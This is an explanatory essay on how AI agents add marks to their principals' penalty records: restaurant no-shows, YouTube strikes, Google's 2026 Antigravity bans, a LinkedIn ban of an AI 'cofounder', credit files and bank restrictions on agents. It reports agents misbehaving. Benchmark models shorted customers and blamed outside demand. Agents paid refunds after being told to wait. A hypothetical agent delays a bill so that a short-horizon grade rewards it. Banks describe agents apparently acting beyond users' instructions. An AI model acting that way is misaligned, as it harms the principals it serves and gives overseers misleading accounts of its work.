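# AI agents and the penalty records of the people they act for

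## Penalty records and the agents that add to them

A penalty record is a stored history of a person's or firm's faults that changes how an institution treats them later. Many institutions use these records. For example, video platforms count strikes, lenders read credit files, and licensing authorities add up points. Each adverse entry, such as a strike or a late payment, is a mark. AI agents, which are systems that take actions like sending, buying, posting or driving, now add to these records while acting for others. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal, and the marks usually go on the principal's record.

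On 10 August 2026 OpenAI (2026) added restaurant reservations to its chatbot ChatGPT, through the booking services OpenTable, Resy and Yelp. Suppose a user asks for a table for four on a Saturday three weeks away. ChatGPT finds one, the user picks a time and the booking is confirmed, so anyone grading the task would score it a success. Two weeks later the user types into the same chat that the dinner is off. But ChatGPT cannot cancel a booking, as Komando (2026) warned in *ChatGPT can book restaurant reservations for you*, and a no-show can bring a strike on the account or a fee. Unless ChatGPT's reply sends the user to OpenTable's own site, the table stays booked and the user is recorded as a no-show. Under OpenTable's *Terms of Use*, diners must cancel at least 30 minutes ahead, and OpenTable suspends the account of anyone who misses four reservations within 12 months, so the user may lose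 the account most of a year after the agent's successful booking.

Restaurateurs have begun to complain about agents' bookings. Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of Golden Steer in New York, told the magazine Grub Street that "AI bookings have the highest likelihood of cancellation" and the most errors, such as a table for five booked for a party of two. Barmann (2026) repeated the remark without figures in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*. A cancellation made in time adds nothing to a diner's penalty record at OpenTable, so the complaint is only indirect evidence that agents harm diners' records.

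### How records differ

OpenTable's rule has a threshold, the level of the record at which a sanction begins. A diner faces no immediate sanction for the first three no-shows but loses the account on the fourth. YouTube has several thresholds. The first breach of its Community Guidelines typically brings a warning. After that, a first strike stops uploads for a week, a second within 90 days of the first stops them for two weeks, and a third in the same 90 days may end the channel permanently. Some thresholds have no number. Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act obliges online platforms to suspend, after a warning, users who "frequently" provide manifestly illegal content, so an agent cannot work out how many more violations would lead to suspension.

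Other penalties increase gradually with each fault instead of taking effect at a threshold. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces SMB Bench, a simulated produce wholesaler in which language models do the buying. Its customers order less after short deliveries, and three weeks of deliveries 10% short reduced their order volume by two-thirds. These customers keep no formal record with a threshold, but their smaller orders reflect past faults. On a sliding scale, every fault has some penalty fairly soon, whereas under a threshold a fault mostly uses up part of the remaining allowance, and the harm it does depends on how many faults came before and how many are likely to follow.

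Marks also expire after different periods. A YouTube strike expires 90 days after it is issued, while OpenTable counts no-shows over 12 months. Waiting may be the only way to clear a mark, since deleting the offending video does not remove a YouTube strike. The longer a mark lasts, the later it can cause harm, because an old mark can still combine with a new one. In the booking example, there is one delay between the agent's act and the mark, and another between the mark and the suspension.

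Whether the agent can see any of this depends on which accounts it can access. OpenTable and YouTube email their notices to the account holder, so an agent that books tables but can't read the inbox gets no signal that anything went wrong. An agent with inbox access might notice. For example, OpenAI lets some paying users have ChatGPT respond when a new Gmail message arrives.

OpenTable treats an AI agent's actions as those of the user running it, so any penalty goes on the user's record. It makes the user responsible for checking what the agent does and accepts no liability. It also forbids automated assistants that it has not authorised. The same reservation can therefore be harmless when made through ChatGPT's official connection but a breach in itself when an unauthorised agent makes it by clicking through the website. On YouTube, someone who uses a second channel to get round a restriction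 may lose every channel they have.

Institutions also sometimes share these records. OpenTable has piloted a tool that gives restaurant groups notes on diners compiled across its network, so a restaurant can have a profile of someone who has never eaten there, according to The Peak's *restaurant service is getting eerily personal*. One label is "late canceler", the New York Post found in *Open Table is spying on you*. Labels like this have no published threshold, and each restaurant decides how to respond to them.

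The last feature to check is appeal, because marks can be wrong. OpenTable sends a no-show notice whenever it receives a report, even an inaccurate one. Diners can dispute the notice, but OpenTable alone decides the outcome. YouTube accepts appeals for 90 days after a warning or strike, according to its *Appeal a Community Guidelines strike or video removal*. Strikes expire at the end of those 90 days anyway, so the deadline matters more for warnings, which expire only if the channel's owner completes a training course. A principal who leaves posting to an agent and seldom opens the notices could miss the deadline and keep the warning.

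### States, rewards and resets

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Its vocabulary makes it possible to say exactly where a penalty record drops out of an agent's training. The state is the situation at one moment: in the restaurant case, the request, the calendar and the free tables. An action is what the agent does next, such as searching, booking or asking a question. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. After each action the agent receives a reward r(s, a), a single number, and the return is the total of those rewards over time. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), a paper on agents that learn to restore their own starting position, the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected value of

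Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), for t from 0 to T,

where T is the last step and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come. With γ at 0.99, a loss of 100 that arrives 90 steps later counts as about 40. With γ at 0.9 it counts as less than 0.01.

An episode is one self-contained run of a task. When it ends, the environment resets to a new starting state drawn from a fixed distribution. Ordinary episodic training assumes a reset every few hundred or few thousand steps, according to *Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024). Researchers also study a harder setting in which the environment may reset only once, at the beginning. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology (2020) distinguish episodes from continuing tasks, which go on without limit. A person's dealings with a bank or a platform are much closer to a continuing task, even when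 the agent handles them one errand at a time.

A penalty record is part of the state in the full sense, since it affects what the principal can do next. Write the state as a pair (x, m), where x is everything about the present errand and m is the number of marks. (Because marks expire, m should strictly be a list of dates.) Let V(x, m) be the value the principal can expect from that point on. The cost of a mark is then

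V(x, m) − V(x, m + 1),

the fall in expected future value that one more mark causes. In life, x changes with every errand and m carries over. In training, the reset returns both to their starting values, if the simulated environment contains m at all. When the episode ends before the sanction, and no reward attaches to the mark itself, a careless run and a careful run can earn the same return.

Language model agents mostly follow this pattern even outside training. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with lasting memory, that developers usually build, deploy and evaluate language model agents as episodic systems, which discard what they learned at the end of each task. The effects of their payments, messages and file deletions remain, and often cannot literally be undone. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any rollback mechanism.

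The violation stays on the record after the agent has forgotten committing it. Warnings are meant for recipients who will remember them, which puts people in a better position than agents. YouTube's *Making our strikes system clear and consistent*, which announced rule changes in 2019, reported that 94% of those who receive a first strike never get a second. The company was defending its own system, however, and some of those people may simply have stopped posting.

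Some tests preserve changes to the environment from one session to the next. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) groups four to six agent sessions into an arc that shares a database. In early trials, agents paid out refunds during sessions in which the simulated user had told them to wait, and later sessions then passed because the refund already existed. The designers therefore count a session as a success only if the required change happens during that session. This rule is sound for measuring memory, which is the test's purpose, but incomplete for penalty records. If a fault in one session makes the task in a later session impossible, the later session is marked as a failure while the earlier one still counts as a success.

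### Three ways to fail

Telling an agent about a person's penalty record solves only the first of three problems. The agent may not know the record exists, because nothing it reads mentions it. It may know about the record but give it no weight, choosing the same actions with three marks as with none. Or it may give the record weight but act too late, after the sanction has begun or the customer has left.

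On Google's developer forum, a user posted a *WARNING* that Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, had recommended a tool and that the user's account was banned by the next day. By then, Google had suspended numerous users of its Antigravity platform over OpenClaw, an open-source agent, according to Digital Watch's *OpenClaw users face account suspensions under Google AI rules*. The model may have lacked information about the rule, but the post doesn't rule out that it had the information and recommended the tool anyway. Nor does the post establish that the tool caused the ban.

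SMB Bench gives firmer evidence that a model can recognize a problem without promptly fixing it. Bansal and colleagues examined 323 simulated quarters in which customers cut their orders after short deliveries. In 69 of them (21.4%), the model wrote that its own short deliveries had caused the drop in orders. In 12 (3.7% of all 323), it wrote this and also protected all six customers within three mornings by switching on automatic local purchases to cover any shortfall. Grok 4.7 identified the cause in 26 runs but did not protect all six customers that quickly in any of them.

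The 3.7% makes the models look somewhat worse than they were, because a few had protected most of their customers by day 14 and had little left to discover. It also doesn't distinguish a buyer that gave the customers no weight from one that acted on the fifth morning, so telling them apart requires reading individual runs. On day 33 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed outside demand for the falling orders, and it didn't switch on protection until day 71. That delay began with a mistake in credit assignment, which is tracing a later loss to the earlier action that caused it.

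An agent can also understand a problem correctly and still act too late. Ding and colleagues describe TriggerBench, which tests whether an agent recalls a stored constraint and acts on it without being prompted. Performance degraded severely as the context, the text the model has to work through, grew longer. An assistant that reads "three no-shows already" at the start of a long conversation may fail to recall it when a booking comes up, even though it would have answered correctly if asked.

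### Several agents, one record

All of this assumes one agent that could, at least in principle, keep count. A principal may have several agents at work, or several sessions of the same agent, and the institution adds their marks together. If agent i has added mᵢ marks, the total is m₁ + m₂ + … plus any marks the principal has added in person. The consequences of the next mark depend on this total, which no agent can work out if it has a count of only its own marks.

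Ordinary product settings can keep one chat from knowing what another has booked. OpenAI explains that in a ChatGPT project with project-only memory, the model cannot refer to conversations outside the project, and that temporary chats use no memory by default. Users may have good reasons to want this separation. But OpenTable allows a diner only one personal reservation per meal time, so two separate chats that each book a table for Saturday dinner break the rule, even though neither would have broken it alone. No-shows also add up across sessions. If four sessions each miss one reservation in a year, treating that as tolerable, the principal loses the account even though each session stayed within its own limit.

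Asking the principal first helps a little. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for longer tasks, asks for confirmation before it completes a reservation or a payment. The principal is the only party who might know the whole record, but asking helps only as far as that person remembers the count. A memory shared by all the agents would keep the count more reliably, though Ding and colleagues cite work in which bias stored in shared histories spread to the agents that read them later, and a wrong count would presumably spread as easily. Where the institution displays the record, an agent can read the total there. YouTube shows violations in the channel's dashboard, and an agent with access to it could check before each upload.

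## Account strikes: Google's bans of AI tool users in 2026

In mid-February 2026 Google began cutting off users of Antigravity, its platform for writing software with AI agents. Many of them had connected their accounts to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands and open files on its user's computer. This let OpenClaw use the Gemini models in their Antigravity subscriptions, which Google intended for its own products. Complaints filled Google's support forums and Reddit from about 12 to 14 February, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site. Users found a notice that Google had disabled the service "for violation of Terms of Service". They said they had received no warning email or grace period and had no obvious way to appeal. Some were paying $250 a month.

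Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity at Google, said on X that "malicious usage" had badly degraded the service for other customers. In the statement, which VentureBeat quoted on 23 February 2026, he acknowledged that some users had not known they were breaking the terms and promised them a way to return. PiunikaWeb reported on 24 February that Google had targeted accounts whose activity came mostly from outside Antigravity, in many cases over 90% of it.

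Some users had not knowingly chosen the connection. In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one subscriber wrote that OpenClaw had been using the Google login by default, and that they noticed only after conversations had taken place. The conversations presumably worked, so no failed task would have alerted the agent to the problem. Organisations could lose many accounts at once. A company wrote in *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?* that Google had blocked more than half of its paid accounts in one day and that work had almost stopped.

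On 27 February Google let back in everyone it had restricted for using third-party tools, but it kept the prohibition. Its FAQ now listed OpenClaw, OpenCode and Claude Code as forbidden with an Antigravity login, and Google directed people who wanted an outside coding agent to use a separate developer key. PiunikaWeb reported that Google also promised clear steps for restoring accounts if it restricted any again.

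### The two-step rule

Google explained how banned users could regain access in discussion 20632 on the GitHub page of Gemini CLI, its command-line tool for the Gemini models. The post referred to an appeal form, according to a user's *Appeal* on the developer forum. On 28 February, RyanShook (2026) linked to the post in a thread on the technology forum Hacker News called *Addressing Antigravity Bans and Reinstating Access*. A commenter there, cube00, wrote that Google bans users without giving a specific reason, restores their access automatically once they fill in the form, and bans them permanently if the system flags them again. This is a critic's summary, so it is less certain that the second ban is permanent than that the form exists.

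If cube00 is right, a restored user can do everything on Antigravity that a user Google never flagged can do, so checking whether the account works would reveal no harm. But the restored user has less remaining budget, which is how much more a principal can accumulate in recorded penalties before reaching a threshold. The restored user would reach the threshold at the next violation, while a user with a clean record could commit one violation without reaching it.

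The difference matters to any agent that later takes over the account. If the agent is considering an unfamiliar extension that would save its principal an hour a week, the likely worst case on a clean account is a suspension of some days or weeks, which might be worth risking. On a restored account, it is permanent loss of the service. The agent has to learn about the first ban from the principal or from old emails, and not everyone received an email. The user who posted *Request for Account Review* (2026) lost access in mid-April after testing OpenCode, about six weeks after Google had promised clear steps, and reported receiving neither a notice nor a form.

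One subscriber's *Appeal* (2026) gives the fullest account of a second suspension. After the first, the subscriber assumed their brief use of OpenClaw was to blame, though they had already removed it. They submitted the form, acknowledged the policy on third-party tools and regained access in three days. Another extension, which they thought only monitored their usage quota, was still running with an automatic feature switched on, and Google suspended them again. The subscriber then decided that this extension had caused both suspensions, uninstalled it and appealed again. The case was still unresolved on 21 May.

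The second diagnosis was also the subscriber's own, and the post contains no confirmation of it from Google. A long wait doesn't prove that the ban was permanent either, since Google may have been slow. But the sequence is what one would expect when a user gets one chance to correct a fault without being told what it was. The subscriber corrected something, and when access came back in three days, that must have looked like proof that the correction was the right one.

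### How far the bans reached

Mohan wrote that Gmail, YouTube and Photos were still working, and Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, told VentureBeat that it had cut access only to Antigravity. But several users on X and Hacker News said they had lost their entire Google accounts. Their best evidence is a screenshot, described by PiunikaWeb, of an email telling one user that Google had disabled their Google account. The email cited a policy violation but gave no exact reason and did not mention OpenClaw.

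In the spring, forum staff were quoting a clause in Google's terms under which using third-party tools could lead to "suspension or termination of your account". The clause didn't specify which account, which left room for users to fear losing more than Antigravity. Some did, because Google also shut them out of Gemini CLI.

Most of the detailed complaints fit Google's version better. The user who opened *Account Suspended for Gemini CLI / Antigravity* wrote that the Gemini web app still worked normally. The subscriber with the quota extension sent the May appeal from the affected account's own email address, which would have been impossible if Google had closed the whole account. Several Hacker News commenters also objected that Google had blocked only its AI tools. The usual ban probably covered only those tools. A few users reported losing their whole accounts, but those losses may have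 had another cause, since Google also runs security systems that can disable an entire account for reasons unrelated to Antigravity. Someone who lost an account that way while using OpenClaw would naturally have blamed OpenClaw.

### The mistaken ban of 28 November

This kind of confusion became public on 28 November, when a developer named Noah posted a screenshot of a disabled Google account that millions of people saw. Sharma's *A Google account ban just went viral* (2026) reports that Noah lost the account during an identity check required to use Antigravity. Many developers took the post as proof that they could lose their email because of a Gemini subscription. Google restored the account within a day. On 30 November it called the suspension "a mistake on our part" that had nothing to do with AI usage, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, blamed "automated account security signals",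 according to IANS's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026).

The notice Noah received had given another reason. It suggested that someone had used the account with several others to violate Google's policies, and that a bot might have created it, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake*. Google would consider deleting the account from 24 October 2027. Noah first blamed Antigravity but, after the account was restored, attributed the ban to activating a trial after a long period of inactivity. An agent that trusted the notice would have learned to avoid multiple accounts, while one that relied on the timing would have learned to avoid Antigravity. According to Google, Noah had done nothing wrong, so neither agent would have identified a real violation.

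Ed Andersen, also a developer, made another complaint that weekend. He had tried to pay for fried chicken with an Android phone and found that Google had frozen his payments account. The freeze stopped his AdSense account, which handles advertising income, and that led to his channel's suspension from YouTube's Partner Program, through which creators earn money. Sharma noted that Andersen did not report losing his whole Google account. Still, the freeze led to sanctions in two other services without a new fault in either, so an agent that considered only the risk to the payments account would have underestimated the loss.

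Google also said it normally warns people who misuse Gemini or Antigravity before disabling only that service. Users said the February bans came without a warning. On 1 December Google rewrote the terms, a change Sharma (2026) covered in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy*. The previous version allowed Google to suspend or terminate "Antigravity and/or Gemini CLI accounts". Under the new terms, Google may suspend violators' access to Antigravity, but they can appeal and their wider Google accounts are not affected. Google also now allows some third-party uses that had been unclear, such as running Antigravity as a subordinate agent inside another coding tool.

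This settles, at least on paper, how far a penalty reaches, but it does less for users with an old violation on record. The new clause specifies neither a number of violations nor an expiry date, so a person whose account Google restored in March still cannot tell from it whether a second violation would be final. The account security system, which caused the November error, can still lock a person out of everything by mistake. Google is expanding text-message verification so that more people can lift such a lock themselves. Noah had millions of viewers and a direct contact at Google DeepMind, but most people in that position, as Sharma observed, have only the appeal form.

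### What an unexplained mark can teach

Wrongful marks make credit assignment harder, and some arithmetic shows by how much. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain extension breaks the rules. Suppose too that in a given month the institution flags one in ten accounts that break them and one in a thousand that do not. (These rates are invented.) If the institution then flags the principal's account, the odds that the extension is forbidden go up by a factor of

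0.1 / 0.001 = 100,

from 1:99 to roughly even. That is a strong reason to remove it. Now let the institution wrongly flag one compliant account in a hundred. The factor falls to 10, and the chance that the extension is forbidden comes out at only about 9%. The agent has paid the same price for a mark that taught it much less.

Missing explanations cause a different problem, which remains even if every mark is deserved. Suppose a principal's computer has six add-on tools and only one breaks the rules. If the notice identifies the tool, one mark is enough. If it doesn't, an agent that removes one tool after each mark may collect six marks before it finds the right one. Under the rule that cube00 described, the second mark is final, so the only safe response to the first is to remove all six tools, including the five harmless ones. The subscriber with the quota extension removed one suspected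 tool and kept another, which is a reasonable way to find a fault in a machine but a poor one when the next mark may be final.

Other users guessed at one cause after another. In the thread *Account Suspended for Gemini CLI / Antigravity*, a user first listed third-party tools, then announced that the root cause was an outdated copy of Antigravity on an old Mac. Google lifted that suspension. On 1 April it emailed the same user about "abusive activity" on Google Cloud Platform, its service for renting computing power, and the user now suspected their own attempts to fix a program that had hung. Nothing in the thread confirms any of these explanations.

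Removing every suspicious tool might not have helped everyone. In *Appeal Request* (2026), a user whom Google banned on 23 June claimed to have used only the official Antigravity program and never to have granted access to anything else. If that is true, the user had no behaviour to change. But people who appeal have a motive to plead innocence, and those whom Google treated correctly have little reason to post, so the forum can't show how often the system was wrong.

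Users learned little from getting their accounts back, either. By the end of March Google's staff were announcing a "system-wide automated unban for all affected accounts". It covered people who had broken the rule and would also have covered anyone flagged by mistake, so users couldn't tell from regaining access which group they were in. One person in *Account Restricted Without WARNING* got back in after two weeks and did not know whether writing to support had helped or whether waiting had been enough. In *False Positive ToS Restriction Appeal*, a user asked Google which settings would prevent another flag, and later wrote that access was back and that they hoped it would last.

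An agent can also read the rules or ask someone who knows them, but it may get them wrong. The user who blamed Gemini for a ban said that the model had guided them through the entire setup, and that they stopped using the tool when it didn't work. Another forum member replied that the user had agreed to the terms and Gemini had not. The reply is correct about who bears the penalty, which is why a model's wrong advice about rules can do serious harm to the principal with little consequence for the model.

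A staff member replied to the same user by quoting the terms, which broadly forbade using third-party "software, tools, or services" to access Antigravity and gave OpenClaw as an example. A retired software engineer in the *WARNING* thread then asked whether the ban covered a single skill downloaded from OpenClaw's collection, an extension for a code editor, or a user's own program retrieved from GitHub after a disk failure. An agent that looked up Google's list of named tools could have avoided those tools, but the list did not include the one that Gemini had reportedly recommended.

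### YouTube's published ladder

YouTube, which Google also owns, keeps a more informative record. It notifies channel owners which content it removed, which policy the content violated, how this affects the channel and what they can do next. The table compares YouTube's rules for Community Guidelines with those for Antigravity as users and Google described them during 2026.

| | Antigravity | YouTube Community Guidelines |
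|---|---|---|
| First violation | Suspension, often without warning by users' accounts | Usually a warning |
| Next violations | Permanent ban on the second, by one commenter's account | One-week freeze, then two weeks, then possible removal of the channel |
| Expiry | None in the clause of 1 December | 90 days for each strike |
| Reason | A general reference to the terms | The content and the policy |

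Because YouTube publishes the expiry period, an agent can plan around it. Suppose a channel received strikes on 1 March and 1 April. The first expires on 30 May. A third strike on 28 May could end the channel, while one on 1 June would be only the second still in force and would bring a two-week freeze. It therefore makes sense to hold back a doubtful video for a few days. An agent can't plan this way for an Antigravity user whose access was restored, because the user doesn't know when, or whether, the first mark stops counting.

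A YouTube warning expires 90 days after the owner completes the policy training. Violating the same policy during that time may bring a strike, whereas violating a different policy after the training brings another warning. An agent therefore needs to know which policy each warning or strike concerns, as well as how many there are. The one-week freeze begins when the owner acknowledges it, not when YouTube issues the strike. During the freeze, YouTube makes scheduled public videos private, and the owner has to schedule them again. If an agent has queued a month of uploads and reported the job done, a freeze would leave a gap in the owner's schedule, even if the strike came from a video the agent had nothing to do with.

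YouTube records copyright strikes separately from Community Guidelines strikes. YouTube's *Strikes FAQ* explains that they come without an initial warning because YouTube removes the video and issues a strike whenever it gets a valid legal request. These strikes also last 90 days, and a first offender must complete a course, Copyright School. A strike can be cleared sooner if the claimant retracts the claim, or through a counter notification in which the channel's owner argues that the removal was a mistake or that the use was fair. An agent that adds a popular song to a video can therefore put a strike on a channel with a clean Community Guidelines record.

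YouTube can terminate a channel without warning for a single case of severe abuse, and it reserves the right to restrict creators at its discretion. An agent can use YouTube's published strike steps to judge ordinary mistakes, but it would be wrong to assume that a channel will always get three strikes before termination.

### LinkedIn's ban of an agent cofounder

LinkedIn's terms do not allow bots to use the service, so an AI agent can break them just by having an account. The journalist Evan Ratliff started a company, HurumoAI, in which every cofounder and employee except him was an AI agent. The agents set up their own LinkedIn profiles, and LinkedIn soon banned all of them except Kyle, the chief executive. Kyle posted advice about start-ups and gathered more than 300 connections. Ratliff thought most of them knew that Kyle was an AI.

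LinkedIn's marketing department then invited Ratliff and Kyle to speak to its staff. They gave a remote talk to over 500 employees, by Ratliff's estimate, and LinkedIn banned Kyle the next day. Ratliff told the story in Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, where he summarised LinkedIn's objection as "inauthentic engagement".

Before the ban, LinkedIn had left Kyle's account alone while it posted regularly, its audience was growing, and the company's own staff had asked to hear from it. An agent that inferred the rules from how LinkedIn treated it would have wrongly concluded that its account was welcome, and after the ban might have concluded that it should not give talks. The bans on Kyle's colleagues were better evidence because their accounts broke the same rule, but Kyle would have had to know about those bans and recognise that it was in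 the same position.

Better posts would not have helped, because the rule concerned who was using the account. Unlike the Google penalties, LinkedIn's ban applied to a profile in the agent's name, and HurumoAI lost Kyle's following. If Kyle had been posting through Ratliff's own profile, Ratliff's account would have been at risk.

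## Credit files and bank records when an agent handles the money

Google and LinkedIn each acted on their own records, but a lender that checks a US credit file also sees problems reported by other lenders. Equifax, Experian and TransUnion each keep a file on most American adults. Banks and card issuers send them updates, usually every month, on what each customer owes and whether the customer has paid on time. Lenders use scores calculated from these files to decide whether to lend and at what rate. The best-known scores come from FICO and generally run from 300 to 850. If an agent mishandles a person's card bill, a bank the agent has never dealt with can therefore charge that person more for a mortgage.

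### How a credit file becomes a score

Payment history makes up about 35% of a FICO score. Amounts owed make up another 30%, and this part depends heavily on the share of available credit a person is using. The rest comes from the length of credit history (15%), new credit (10%) and the mix of loan types (10%). FICO gives these weights for the general population and warns that they vary from person to person, so an agent can't use them to calculate how much a particular mistake will lower a person's score.

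Lenders generally report a missed payment only once it is 30 days overdue, and they report it as more serious at 60 and 90 days. A card bill paid ten days late brings a fee and interest but normally no entry on the credit file. An agent that knows the due date can work out exactly when an unpaid bill will reach the 30-day threshold.

The share of credit used is much easier to repair. Someone who owes $1,800 on cards with a combined limit of $6,000 is using 30%. Most versions of the FICO score use only the latest balance each lender has reported, so a high balance stops lowering the score soon after the person pays it down.

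Applying for credit usually leads to a hard inquiry, an entry showing that a lender checked the file. According to FICO, one inquiry lowers most people's scores by fewer than five points. Newer versions of the score count all mortgage inquiries within 45 days as one, so an agent can compare mortgage lenders in that period with little effect on the score. Each card application counts separately. Many card issuers offer a preapproval check that doesn't affect the score, so an agent can compare cards without applying for any.

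According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), late payments and most other negative entries can stay on a credit file for seven years, and bankruptcies for up to ten. Hard inquiries stay for two years, though FICO counts them only for the first 12 months.

In 2011 FICO estimated that a single mortgage payment 30 days late would take 90 to 110 points off a credit score of 780 and 60 to 80 points off a score of 680. Full recovery would take about three years for the person who started at 780 and about nine months for the person who started at 680. The estimates are old and concern mortgages, so they are only a rough guide to the effect of a late card payment today. But they suggest that the first late payment on a clean file is especially harmful, whereas under OpenTable's rule the harm comes with the last no-show. An agent that became careful only once a record looked bad would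 therefore do the most harm to the principals with the best credit.

### A month's gain and a seven-year entry

Suppose a household tells its agent to keep as much cash in savings as it can and to collect some sign-up bonuses. The agent doesn't pay an $1,800 card bill due on 5 March 2027, and leaves the money in a savings account that pays 4%. It also applies for four new cards and is approved for two, and the household's ordinary spending earns a $200 bonus on each. On 31 March the agent reports a gain of $405, made up of $400 in bonuses and about $5 in interest, and savings $1,800 higher than if it had paid the bill. These figures are correct, and the credit file doesn't show a late payment yet because the bill is only 26 days overdue.

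The agent pays on 9 April, when the bill is 35 days overdue. If it had paid six days earlier, on 3 April, there would normally have been no late entry, and the household would have earned $1.18 less.

The agent could have avoided the mark by paying only the minimum, because an issuer treats an account as up to date if the minimum payment arrives on time. If the minimum was $40, holding it until the end of March earned 11 cents. A test that graded the household's cash on 31 March would reward the agent for those 11 cents and end before the mark appeared.

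| Entry | When it arises | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Four hard inquiries | March 2027 | Until March 2029, though FICO stops counting them in March 2028 |
| Two new accounts | Spring 2027 | While they are open, and usually up to ten years after closing |
| Unpaid card balance | The issuer's next monthly update | Until the issuer reports a lower one |
| Payment 30 days late | April 2027 | Until 2034 |

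The new accounts hurt the household's credit by shortening its average age, but they also help by raising the combined limit, which lowers the share the household is using. The missed bill also costs money. At a card rate of 22%, 35 days of interest on $1,800 comes to about $38, and the issuer might add a $30 late fee. The household would still be more than $300 ahead after these charges, so an agent that checked only the next two bank statements would still count the plan as a success.

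How much the late payment costs depends on whether the household borrows. If it takes out a 30-year mortgage of $300,000 and the lower score raises the rate from 6.5% to 6.75%, it will pay about $50 more every month, and the March gain will be gone within nine months. If it borrows nothing before 2034, the entry may cost it very little. The agent can't tell from a bank balance which is more likely, so it would have to ask whether anyone plans to buy a house.

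### Files on closed bank accounts

Banks use a separate set of files to decide whether to let someone open an ordinary account. The best known belongs to ChexSystems, which collects reports from banks about accounts they closed over an unpaid negative balance or suspected fraud. ChexSystems generally keeps these reports for five years. Early Warning Services, a competitor owned by several large banks, may keep its reports for seven. These records normally stay out of the three main credit files unless the bank passes the unpaid debt to a collection agency.

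An agent can damage its principal's banking record while trying to earn them more interest. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, by Albu (2026), describes a warning from the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that AI assistants might start moving households' spare money, without being asked, to accounts that pay 3.3% to 5%. The average US checking account pays 0.1%, so moving $5,000 to an account that pays 4% would earn an extra $195 a year. But if the agent moves too much and an automatic payment then comes due, the checking account may be overdrawn. A customer who tops it up promptly will probably owe no more than a fee. If nobody notices, perhaps because the principal has stopped reading the bank's emails, the bank may eventually close the account and report the debt, and other banks may then refuse to open a new one.

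Banks also pay people bonuses to open checking accounts. Many banks check ChexSystems before they accept a new customer, and ChexSystems records those checks too. An agent that opens accounts at several banks to collect bonuses may make the next bank wary of its principal, even if the principal's credit score doesn't change.

### What the banks blocked in October 2026

In October 2026 several large US banks began restricting outside agents in their customers' accounts after detecting agents that logged in with a customer's username and password (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*, Axios, 22 October). In most cases the customer had given permission, but most banks require people to log in themselves. Some banks had also tracked agents that phoned call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Many banks couldn't tell whether a user had directed an agent's actions, and one executive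 said it was hard to know whether the user had authorised the agent at all.

Citi does not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or carry out transactions, though customers can still give some approved services read-only access. Bank of America said on 14 October that it was limiting agents' access to deposits until it had worked out who is liable for the payments they authorise. Albu reports that the bank also wants a human to approve money leaving an account, and that it is working with agent providers to prevent cases in which customers can't trace money an agent has moved. JPMorgan Chase is keeping outside agents out while it builds its own tools. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called letting them in "just too risky", according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). Morgan Stanley and the brokerage Charles Schwab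 are also blocking agents. As a result, agents may look at accounts but can't move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

The evidence that agents were acting on their own is weak. It comes from Mills's unnamed sources, and no public account describes a specific transfer that the customer did not want. Morgan Stanley told Mills that it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, gets a daily report of how many agents the company has blocked and said "it's not many". There is better evidence that customers shared their passwords, because the banks can detect those logins and the customers have little reason to hide them.

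The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Apollo's economist calculated that paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. Executives told regulators about this risk as well as the risks to customers. Both concerns can be real, but a ban on agents moving money protects these deposits whether or not agents are dangerous.

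The restrictions can both protect and harm a principal's credit file. An agent that can't move money can't empty the checking account. But if a bank locks an agent out a month after a household hands over its bills, any bill the agent had planned to pay manually will go unpaid until somebody notices. With read-only access, the agent could warn the principal before a payment is missed, if it checks the due dates and the principal reads its messages.

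### Who pays when the agent has the login

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, sets the rules for debit cards and electronic transfers from US consumers' accounts. The bank usually has to bear most or all of the loss from an unauthorised transfer if the customer reports it in time. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer made it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it. BankersOnline's *Part 1005* excludes from this definition transfers made by someone who received the "access device" from the customer, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person's transfers were no longer authorised. Access devices include cards, PINs and other means of starting a transfer, according to CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*.

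The exception applies even when the person goes beyond the customer's instructions. *Regulation and Compliance*, an anonymous online guide to payments by agents, quotes the official interpretation on this point and concludes that a customer whose agent spends more than instructed has no claim against the bank under Regulation E. The bank source in Dunya News's story took the same view of customers who share their logins.

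Arguing that software is not a "person", which the regulation defines as a human being or an organisation, probably wouldn't help the customer. The definition of an unauthorised transfer also requires a person other than the customer to have made it, so if the agent isn't a person, the transfer looks like the customer's own. If the person is instead the company that runs the agent, the customer gave that company the login. Even so, Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warned that agents could "dramatically increase bank liability", and Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect the growing use of agents to lead to litigation.

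Customers can limit their liability by telling the bank that they have withdrawn the agent's authority, because the exception doesn't apply to transfers made after that notice. The regulation's rules for reporting losses, published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), let a customer notify the bank in person, by phone or in writing. Deleting the agent's app doesn't notify the bank, so the customer may still be liable if the company behind the agent keeps the login and uses it.

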